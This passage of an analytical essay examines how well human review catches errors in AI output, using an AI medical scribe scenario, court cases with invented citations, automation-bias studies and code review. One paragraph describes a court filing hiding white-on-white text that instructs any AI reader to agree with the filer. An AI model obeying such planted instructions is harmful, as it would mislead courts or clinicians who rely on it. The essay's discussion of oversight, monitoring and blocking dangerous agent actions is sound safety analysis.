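The wrong dose supports the second premise because anyone with the recording can see the mistake. Other hazards cannot be detected from an individual summary.

Suppose a speech-recognition program handles one accent worse than others, and 4% of summaries for patients with that accent contain an error, compared with 2% for everyone else. A doctor sees 20 patients a day, two of whom have the accent. Even if she catches every error, she will correct one for this group about every 12 working days and one for the other patients about every three. She could easily conclude that the software makes errors more often for the larger group.

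Someone would need about 1,140 checked summaries from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This doctor would need more than two years to see that many patients with the accent. Some differences would not count as errors, because the summaries for one group might describe symptoms in less detail even though every sentence is accurate.

The remedy is a test that compares groups, using records from many clinics. D is better placed to run it than E, though the test needs sensitive data on patients' accents or backgrounds. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) includes questions about whether a team measures such disparities and what it will do if a model gives worse results for a particular group. Individual review still reduces the number of errors that reach patients. But if doctors catch three quarters of the errors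 in both groups, 1% of summaries for patients with the accent will still be wrong, compared with 0.5% for the others.

A data leak may not affect the output. If an intruder copies transcripts from B's computers, the summaries E receives can still be perfect. E needs other controls: encryption, limits on who can open the transcripts, early deletion and a record of access. Occasionally a leak is visible in the output, for example when another patient's name appears in a summary. The reviewer can keep the name out of the record, but has already read information about a patient they may have no connection to.

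Omissions are harder to notice than false statements. Suppose a patient tells her doctor that penicillin once gave her a rash, and the generated summary of the visit leaves this out but is otherwise accurate. The doctor might remember the rash, but a colleague who signs the summary has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

The colleague needs the recording, and preferably a program that lists every drug, dose and allergy mentioned in it and marks those missing from the summary. The program has to work from the complete recording, because the transcript that D's software shortened lacks the sentence the model missed.

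An agent may cause harm before anyone reviews its output. If the clinic's agent sends a prescription to the pharmacy as soon as the visit ends and the doctor reads the summary two hours later, her check is monitoring, even if the clinic calls it review. This case needs a technical block that lets the agent draft a prescription but not send it without the doctor's release. She should see the order exactly as the pharmacy will receive it, because the agent's description of the order is also generated and may be wrong. Requiring approval for every step would make the agent useless, so E could let it look up allergies freely and require approval only for actions that are dangerous or hard to reverse.

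### What the deployer can check alone

Lawyers are the best example for the third premise. A lawyer can check whether a cited case exists by looking it up in a legal database, without help from the company that trained the model. American courts treat such checks as part of the job. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes a Florida appeal court that called reading the authorities they cite a fundamental duty of lawyers. The lawyer in that case had not verified that three cases supported her claims, and the court decided to refer the matter.

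A reviewer needs access to the sources that an output cites. According to the Florida Bar, a federal court suspended a lawyer for a year in March 2024 over filings that cited inaccurate authorities. He told a grievance committee that he may have used AI to draft the filings but had not been able to check the excerpts and citations.

E's position lies between these two. It made the recording, but D's software may store it, and D might delete the audio to protect patients' privacy once the summary exists. The doctor could then compare the summary only with her memory or with a transcript that may contain the same mistake. The third premise is therefore true for E only if E keeps its own copy or gets D to agree to keep the recording until a doctor has signed the summary. E should ask for either arrangement before it buys the software.

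A reviewer who opens the same file as the machine may still miss text that the machine reads. In *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, another case that Karl Hopkins describes, a man representing himself hid tiny white text on a white background in his court filings. Most of it consisted of instructions for any AI system reading the document to agree with him. The trick failed because the Connecticut court was not using AI to decide the filing. But a referral letter with similar hidden text could reach C's service, and a doctor who opened the letter would see nothing unusual. D could reduce this risk by showing the doctor the text that the program extracted from the letter.

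Checking outputs also takes up the deployer's staff time. Karl Hopkins gives the example of a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but whose output takes an experienced employee fifteen minutes to verify. He accepts that this can be sensible if the organisation counts the work and knows who is doing it. E will therefore spend some of the time the software saves on checking.

Lastly, the third premise covers only finding the error. A doctor can correct the dose in one patient's record without knowing anything about A's model or C's prompt, but E still needs its suppliers' help to stop the same mistake from recurring.

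### The JMOR case and the wrong version

Reviewing an output helps only if the organisation then uses the reviewed version. According to Karl Hopkins, a Florida lawyer in *JMOR Properties v. Artist Alley Townhomes* told the appeal court that he had found fabricated authorities in an AI-generated draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version, but that the uncorrected draft had still reached the court.

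Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal gave its own account in *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC*, an opinion of 12 August 2026. JMOR had asked the court to review an order from a trial judge in Palm Beach County. The opinion concerns an order to show cause, which requires someone to explain why the court should not penalise them, and the judges considered the lawyer's response of 10 July. No one appeared for the other side, so apparently no opposing lawyer was there to point out the false citations.

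A law firm's digest, Carlton Fields' *Florida Appeals Court Decisions Week of August 10* (2026), lists the subjects of the case as AI citations, controlling law, attorney competence and bar referral. The lawyer's explanation evidently did not settle the matter, and the court's concerns seem to have gone beyond a mix-up of files. The explanation is also his own, and he had an obvious interest in showing he had checked the draft. The case illustrates well how a review can fail after the draft has been checked, but it is weaker evidence of what happened in his office.

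Different versions of a filing also caused trouble in *Rivera v. Triad* (2026), a US federal case. The plaintiffs' lawyers filed a response, then emailed the judge's chambers and their opponents a different version, which they told their opponents was the accurate one. Several of the differences were in the citations.

The clinic could easily make the same mistake. A doctor might correct the dose on D's screen an hour after the software sent the first draft to the pharmacy. Or C's service might write a new summary when a colleague opens the record, replacing the one the doctor corrected.

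As a remedy, Karl Hopkins suggests tying each approval to a particular version. One way to do this is with a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing 5 to 50 anywhere in the file produces a different code. D's software could store the code of the summary the doctor approved and refuse to send a summary with any other code. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* already includes a question about whether teams verify their datasets with hashes, and the same technique would work for outputs.

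### What a signature adds

The sixth premise is plainly true of lawyers in American courts. The US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit suspected that AI had invented the authorities in one reply brief. It noted that by signing a brief, counsel vouches for its contents, whether counsel, a non-lawyer or an AI platform wrote them. The opinion in *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026) is similarly strict and rejects ignorance of AI's risks as an excuse for not checking its output.

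Some lawyers accept this without argument. In Buchalter's *Response to Order to Show Cause by Plaintiff and Plaintiff’s Counsel*, a law firm's reply to a court order of October 2025, the lawyer who drafted and signed a filing admits sole responsibility for its two invented citations and expressly clears his client and the client's other lawyers.

This is fair because he could have looked up both citations. A doctor who signs a summary can answer for whether she compared the dose with the recording, but she can't explain why the model wrote 50 or why C kept an outdated dosing sheet. If the clinic's investigation stops at her signature, C may never hear about the problem with the sheet. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over.

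The signature also protects the patient less than it may seem to, since E and D can both be liable without it. But it can provide a person who can explain what happened at the last step. For this, it should record a specific check, such as "I compared every dose with the recording", because a name alone does not show what the doctor did.

*Florida Supreme Court adopts new AI courtroom rules amid rampant misuse* (LaGrone, 2026) reports that lawyers and people representing themselves will have to certify that what they cite in court filings exists and is accurate, or face sanctions. They could still certify falsely, but they will at least know what to check.

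### What official bodies ask for

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed requirements for human oversight. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information shows it to be wrong. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

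The Act covers competence and the power to override. It does not expressly require that overseers have enough time, although the duty to support them might include it. It also does not generally require a person to check every output. Article 14 requires this only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. For those systems, at least two competent people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If D's software is high-risk, E could perhaps meet its duty by monitoring the software and keeping the power to switch it off, without a doctor comparing each dose.

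UK guidance is less formal, but it includes some of the right questions. If a product relies on a human in the loop, the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* tells teams to ask whether that person has the expertise and information to do the job effectively, and what training and additional resources they might need. A separate question is whether the people responsible for a system have the authority to get the information they need to bring about change. The additional resources could include time, but a busy team might not read it that way. According to Karl Hopkins, UK government guidance does recognise that meaningful oversight depends on enough time, as well as expertise and authority.

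The British government's 2025 *AI Playbook* puts more weight on testing before launch and regular checks of the live service when human review is impractical, as with a chatbot that must reply too quickly for a person to read each answer first. This approach seems more honest than calling those checks human review.

The US standards agency NIST published a voluntary profile for generative AI in 2024. One passage states that using such systems may warrant "additional human review" but doesn't define the term, so a company could satisfy that wording with any of the four practices. Elsewhere, the profile recommends verifying the sources and citations in outputs during testing and monitoring. It also lists automation bias among the risks of combining people with generative AI.

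Among professional bodies, the American Bar Association comes closest to requiring a check against sources. Under its Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, a lawyer's existing duty of competence includes an appropriate degree of independent verification or review, depending on the tool and the task. That flexibility makes sense, since a list of ideas for a meeting needs less checking than a brief. But it leaves lawyers to decide how much checking is enough, and the lawyers in the Florida cases misjudged this.

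In medicine, the American Medical Association's 2023 principles call for specified points at which a person intervenes in clinical decisions influenced by AI. They say that doctors should apply clinical judgement earlier when the possible harm to the patient is greater. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license American doctors, said in 2024 that doctors remain responsible for how they use AI. Neither body specifies how long a doctor should have to review each summary.

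## How well human review catches errors

A doctor at clinic E may miss the 50 even with the recording, five free minutes and the authority to correct the summary. Nobody knows how often this happens with products like D's. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026) point out in *From authoring to editing* that studies of AI scribes have measured time saved, workload and burnout, but not whether doctors catch the errors in a draft before they sign it. The evidence has to come from studies of similar tasks, in which researchers deliberately gave people wrong output or counted the errors they missed at work.

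The most relevant experiment is probably a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which primary-care doctors answered patients' messages with the help of AI-written drafts. Some drafts contained planted errors, and many doctors sent replies with the errors still in them. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, doctors in pilot projects seldom used such drafts and edited nearly all the ones they sent. This edit rate doesn't measure how many errors doctors catch, because a doctor might shorten a draft and add a friendlier greeting but leave a wrong dose unchanged.

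### Doctors who receive wrong advice

NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Some received error-free suggestions, and the others received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% consulted the model, and the group given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so general training didn't fully protect them. However, part of the gap may come from correct advice helping the comparison group rather than from errors harming the other.

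*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model did well on its own. The benefit of a capable model may therefore depend partly on how its output fits into the way doctors reason.

The form of the advice may matter too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases with scans. A control group worked alone, while three other groups saw GPT-4's diagnosis in different forms, including any mistakes. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, the radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis this often:

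| Form of the advice | Explanation was correct | Explanation was also wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses, ranked by likelihood | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | No such cases | 30.4% |

The ranked list may have been persuasive because it resembles the way doctors reason. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning did best overall, 12.2 percentage points above the control group. However, the model was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the form. The errors were not always on the same cases across forms, so the table partly compares different errors. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases that the model got right in every form or wrong in every form, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

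Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but even very experienced reviewers can miss many of them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

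In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred mainly in tasks that required a decision. Working together tended to help when the person was better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. Current models outperform people on many more tasks than the older systems used in these experiments, so cases where adding a person hurts are probably more common now.

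Reviewers can also reject good advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in which experts examined 1,000 alerts from a language model and judged 91.8% definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the alerts and partly followed another 57.3%. The experts considered the clinicians' decisions unjustified in 71.6% of cases. A clinic therefore can't judge how well its clinicians review alerts by how often they disagree with the software.

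### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias was a concern in aviation long before doctors had language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error it causes. A doctor makes an error of commission if she remembers prescribing 5 milligrams but accepts an AI-generated summary that says 50. She makes an error of omission if she fails to record a patient's penicillin rash because the summary doesn't mention it.

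Some reliance on the software is sensible. A doctor who has checked 99 correct summaries has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, and checking it takes time. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an output is harder to verify. If checking one dose means searching a 40-minute recording, many doctors will probably trust the summary. The paper also reports that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer.

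People also tend to overlook things they rarely see. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If a doctor signs 20 summaries a day and 1% of them contain a wrong dose, she gets such a summary about every five working days, which is rare enough that she might overlook the error for the same reason.

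An experiment with Claude Code suggests that fatigue makes human reviewers miss more errors. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one of its requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests.

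The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less about damage. Anthropic also used the study to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. However, its figures from ordinary use are consistent with the study. Users approve 97% of permission requests, and 62% of users have at some point turned the requests off, either altogether or for a major class of commands.

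A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would have the same rate if only 3% of the commands deserved refusal. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes before it starts work. Plans may be wrong more often than single commands, or users may pay more attention when they have one substantial decision to make instead of many small ones.

Even an attentive reviewer may lack the information needed to recognise an error. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a test of AI reviewers on short programs that each contained one planted bug. Some bugs were standard coding mistakes, while others broke a rule that the code did not reveal. For example, one program called for aircraft maintenance only when a plane had reached both its flying-hour limit and its flight limit, although either should have been enough. The reviewers' detection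 rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much specialist knowledge was needed to spot the bug. A human reviewer who didn't know the maintenance rule would have the same difficulty.

Omissions in medical notes are harder to notice than invented content, and the missing information is often something the patient said. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes a study in which Asgari and colleagues examined 12,999 sentences and found rates of 1.47% for invented content and 3.45% for omissions.

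### People reviewing AI-written code

Programmers have some advantages over doctors as reviewers, because they can run the code and see exactly what changed, but much AI-written code gets no human check. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) studied pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program, on GitHub. It found that most AI-generated pull requests received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing of the rest. People who took part often told an agent what to do next instead of assessing the code themselves.

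Human reviewers may be unable to keep up with AI-written code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company with a "2x" mandate, where AI sped up coding but human review capacity stayed about the same. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Later in the study, the company began to let some changes through with only an AI review.

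The remaining human reviews don't look careless. After the mandate, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than comparable changes, but did not go through more rounds of revision. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a separate analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code than for human-written code. Both results suggest that AI-written code takes more effort to review, which makes the shortage of time worse.

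*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring how many bugs people catch than counts of comments and rounds do. It collects 1,000 past changes to open-source programs, each of which introduced a bug that a person later identified. In half of them, a human reviewer caught the bug before the change became part of the program, and in the other half people found it only afterwards. The human catch rate is 50% only because the researchers chose equal numbers of each. People probably wrote most of the code, since the changes go back to 2015.

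The best AI reviewer, using Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs within its first five comments. People were better than AI reviewers at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at spotting severe bugs. Giving people an AI's comments doesn't necessarily combine these strengths. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-generated reviews found more minor problems but no additional serious ones, and saved no time.

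### Clinics, courts and a government report

Calculating how often review fails in practice requires a count of the errors reviewers faced. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) provides such a count from 16 clinics in Kenya, where clinicians could ask a language model for advice on a visit. A panel of doctors examined 1,469 of these visits and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115. Clinicians had fully adopted this advice in 25 cases, partly adopted it in 42, and not acted on it in 48 (42%).

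Follow-up found no resulting harm to patients. The model also removed or reduced risks in the clinicians' own notes in 118 visits, while harmful advice got through in 67. The clinics may well have been safer with the model than without it, although these counts don't measure how serious each risk was.

Review seems to work much better on some drafts than on others. *For the record* cites a finding that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, a reduction of almost nine tenths. Errors were so common in these notes that reviewers had good reason to look for them.

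Some evidence also suggests that doctors do not simply copy what a model writes. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in real clinics in which a classifier could not tell the notes of doctors assisted by a chatbot from those of doctors working without one. But the trial didn't test how doctors respond to planted errors, so doctors might still miss a chatbot's mistakes.

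The best-known failures of review come from the courts. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a database of legal decisions about AI-generated citations and other invented material. Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports 2,334 cases as of 23 November 2026. Cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools, and he doesn't think invented citations are a major problem.

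The Australian government paid Deloitte about 440,000 Australian dollars for a report on its welfare compliance system and published it in 2025. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed references to works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a language model and agreed to refund part of the fee. Both Deloitte and the government department could have looked up the references before publication, but an outsider who knew the subject found the problem.

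Neither the court cases nor the Deloitte report gives a failure rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted documents there were in total. The 376 court cases in the third quarter would be 3.8% of 10,000 AI-assisted filings, but only 0.04% of a million.

The count of failures is also incomplete. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin), by its own description, mostly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It misses false citations that nobody noticed and those that a careful lawyer deleted before filing, which are the cases where review worked. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) adds that most of the cases involve people without a lawyer, so many of the filings may never have had a competent review.

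The decline could also be smaller than it looks, because the figures for recent quarters may rise as Charlotin finds more cases. His database grew by 879 cases in about six months, to 1,455 on 17 May, but the quarterly figures account for only about 700 cases in that period. The others are presumably older cases that he found late.

### How many errors get through

Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 outputs are wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors. The reviewer stops 30 and lets 20 through. The table compares this with a better model and with two ways of adding a second reviewer:

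| Arrangement | Wrong outputs | Caught by the first reviewer | Caught by the second reviewer | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer who catches 60% | 50 | 30 | None | 20 |
| A better model, but the reviewer catches only 20% | 25 | 5 | None | 20 |
| Two independent reviewers who each catch 60% | 50 | 30 | 12 | 8 |
| A second reviewer who catches 20% of what the first missed | 50 | 30 | 4 | 16 |

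In the second row, the better model halves the number of errors, but the reviewer's loss of vigilance cancels the whole benefit. In the experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, however, volunteers missed fewer tools in total when tools were rare, even though they missed a much larger share of them: 3 of 10 per 1,000 images, compared with 35 of 500 when tools were common. A better model will therefore probably reduce the number of errors that get through, though by less than the drop in its own error rate suggests.

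A second reviewer helps less if it misses the same errors as the first. Yang and colleagues' results give a rough measure of this overlap between human and AI reviewers. Their best AI reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught but only 64.2% of those they had missed, so some bugs are evidently harder for both. Human reviewers had caught half the bugs in the benchmark. If the AI had reviewed after them, the two together would have found 82.1% of the bugs, the average of 100% for the half that people caught and 64.2% for the half they missed.

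In Anthropic's experiment, human review added almost nothing to an automated check. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and human testers refused only six (5%) of the 116 it allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, raising the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. The automated check added far more to human review, blocking 800 of the 910 commands that people had approved.

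A second reviewer at clinic E might also check less carefully after seeing the first doctor's signature. To make the second check independent, the clinic could hide the first doctor's decision or give the second doctor a different task, such as listening to the recording and writing down every dose before opening the summary.

### Does a review requirement make flawed systems acceptable?

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, objects to the review requirement itself. He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect of them, and that the requirement makes flawed systems seem more legitimate than they are. An agency whose software makes too many mistakes can reply that a person always makes the final decision, which draws attention away from whether the agency should use the software at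 all.

The clinic could make this mistake when it chooses a product. Suppose E can buy software that gets 50 of 1,000 summaries wrong or a more expensive version that gets 25 wrong. It chooses the cheaper one because doctors will review the summaries. If they catch 40% of the errors, 30 get through, which is more than the 25 the better software would have made without review. If they catch 60%, 20 get through. Review makes up for the worse product only if the doctors catch more than half of the errors, and E is unlikely to know whether they do.

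Green complains that policies assume human review works without testing it. Some review does work well, as the results for speech recognition suggest, and E could also buy the better software and review its output. These points are fair, but they don't answer his complaint. He proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and show evidence that its form of oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to examine this justification. A full public process would be excessive for a small clinic, but the clinic could reasonably demand error rates from D and test its own doctors.

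Elish objects that the reviewer absorbs the blame when something goes wrong, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. She calls this the "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand. Much of the attention afterwards went to the pilots' mistakes, although automation had given them little practice at this kind of flying.

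Suppose a doctor signs 20 summaries a day, 1% of them contain a wrong dose, and she catches 60% of those. Over 220 working days she will sign about 18 summaries with a wrong dose, even if she is never less careful than usual. It would therefore be unfair to treat each one as a personal lapse, and punishing her would not reduce the number of errors the next doctor misses.

One argument for holding reviewers responsible is that somebody has to be responsible for the last step, and a reviewer who could never be blamed would have little reason to take care. This is convincing when the check is easy and reliable, such as looking up whether a court case exists. It is less convincing when the clinic gives a doctor 30 seconds per summary and no link to the recording. The doctor should be responsible for doing the check the clinic asked for, and E and D for whether that check, done properly, catches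 enough errors.

### Improving the check

How well reviewers catch errors varies greatly from one task to another, so it makes sense to ask which changes would help.

#### Links to sources

D could link each dose to the few seconds of the recording in which the doctor says it. If people defer more when checking is difficult, this should help, and it would cost little. But a link doesn't guarantee that the source supports the claim. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that retrieve real documents still gave false information 17% to 33% of the time. Links also can't help with omissions, since an allergy missing from the summary has no link.

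#### Planted test errors

Airports insert artificial images of weapons into X-ray scans to test security staff and keep them alert. Raka and colleagues propose a similar exercise for medical training, in which trainees correct notes containing planted errors and then compare how many they caught with how many they thought they had caught. The proposal still needs testing. Karl Hopkins would also want organisations to test whether reviewers can catch realistic failures under their normal working conditions, since a doctor who does well in a quiet classroom may do badly at the end of a clinic.

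A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches errors. If a doctor catches 12 of 20 planted errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be between about 39% and 78%. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 69%. A clinic could pool results from all its doctors to judge the review procedure, without ranking individuals on a handful of errors. The test should use invented patients so that a missed error can't end up in a real record.

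#### Risk-based sampling

E could ask doctors to check fewer summaries more thoroughly. Suppose they have time to check 300 of 1,000 summaries carefully and catch 90% of the errors in those. If E picks the 300 at random, they should contain 15 of the 50 errors, and the doctors will stop 13 or 14. If E picks summaries with new prescriptions and dangerous drugs, and these contain 40 of the errors, the doctors will stop 36. That is six more than they would stop by reading all 1,000 quickly and catching 60%.

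The benefit depends on how well E can predict where the errors are. If the selected summaries contained only 30 of the 50 errors, the doctors would catch 27 and the quick reading would be better. E therefore also needs to check some low-risk summaries to find out what its selection misses.

Ratings of a sample are also easy to misread, because reviewers can count only the errors they notice. In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 doctors used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them, or 4.7%. Their ratings depended on both the quality of the notes and how carefully the doctors checked them. An independent reviewer who compared the notes with the recordings would give a better estimate of quality.

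#### Protected time

*For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-written draft. For 20 patients, that would be 90 minutes a day. A study of 8,581 clinicians cited by Raka and colleagues found that those who adopted AI scribes saved an average of 13 minutes in the records system per eight hours of scheduled time. That figure already accounts for whatever editing they did, but if E asked its doctors to spend two more minutes on each of 20 summaries, the extra 40 minutes would exceed the saving.

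Trainee doctors saved much more time, 94 minutes per eight hours, so they would have time for a thorough check, but they also have the least experience recognising errors. None of these studies shows how many more errors doctors catch when they have more time. E could test this by planting the same errors in summaries and allowing two minutes to check each one, then five. If the extra time made no difference, the problem would lie in the sources or the screen, and E could use that time for something else.

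#### A second model as checker

The best evidence for using a second model in human review comes from a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Doctors in the treatment arm also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three models of different families. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that these doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

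The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the other models. Half of its six cases contained errors, a far higher share than a doctor would normally see. If errors were rarer, most of the lights would be green and doctors might stop looking at them.

The evidence on correlated errors suggests that a checking model can also make the same mistakes as the first model, and it can lack the knowledge a task requires. Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers' performance dropped by up to 25.5% on two large private code collections, partly because finding more of the bugs there required knowledge of the project. A model that checks E's summaries might similarly lack the information that the clinic uses an unusually low starting dose of some drug. Anthropic reports good results for its automated check but still recommends that people review high-stakes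 changes to production systems.

C's comparison program may be more reliable than another language model for catching the clinic's wrong dose. A language model would be more useful for catching omissions, such as the penicillin rash, because it can recognise an allergy however the patient describes it. Either tool should show the doctor the relevant part of the recording along with its warning. E would then need to plant some errors that the tool flags and some that it misses, and measure whether doctors still catch the ones it misses.
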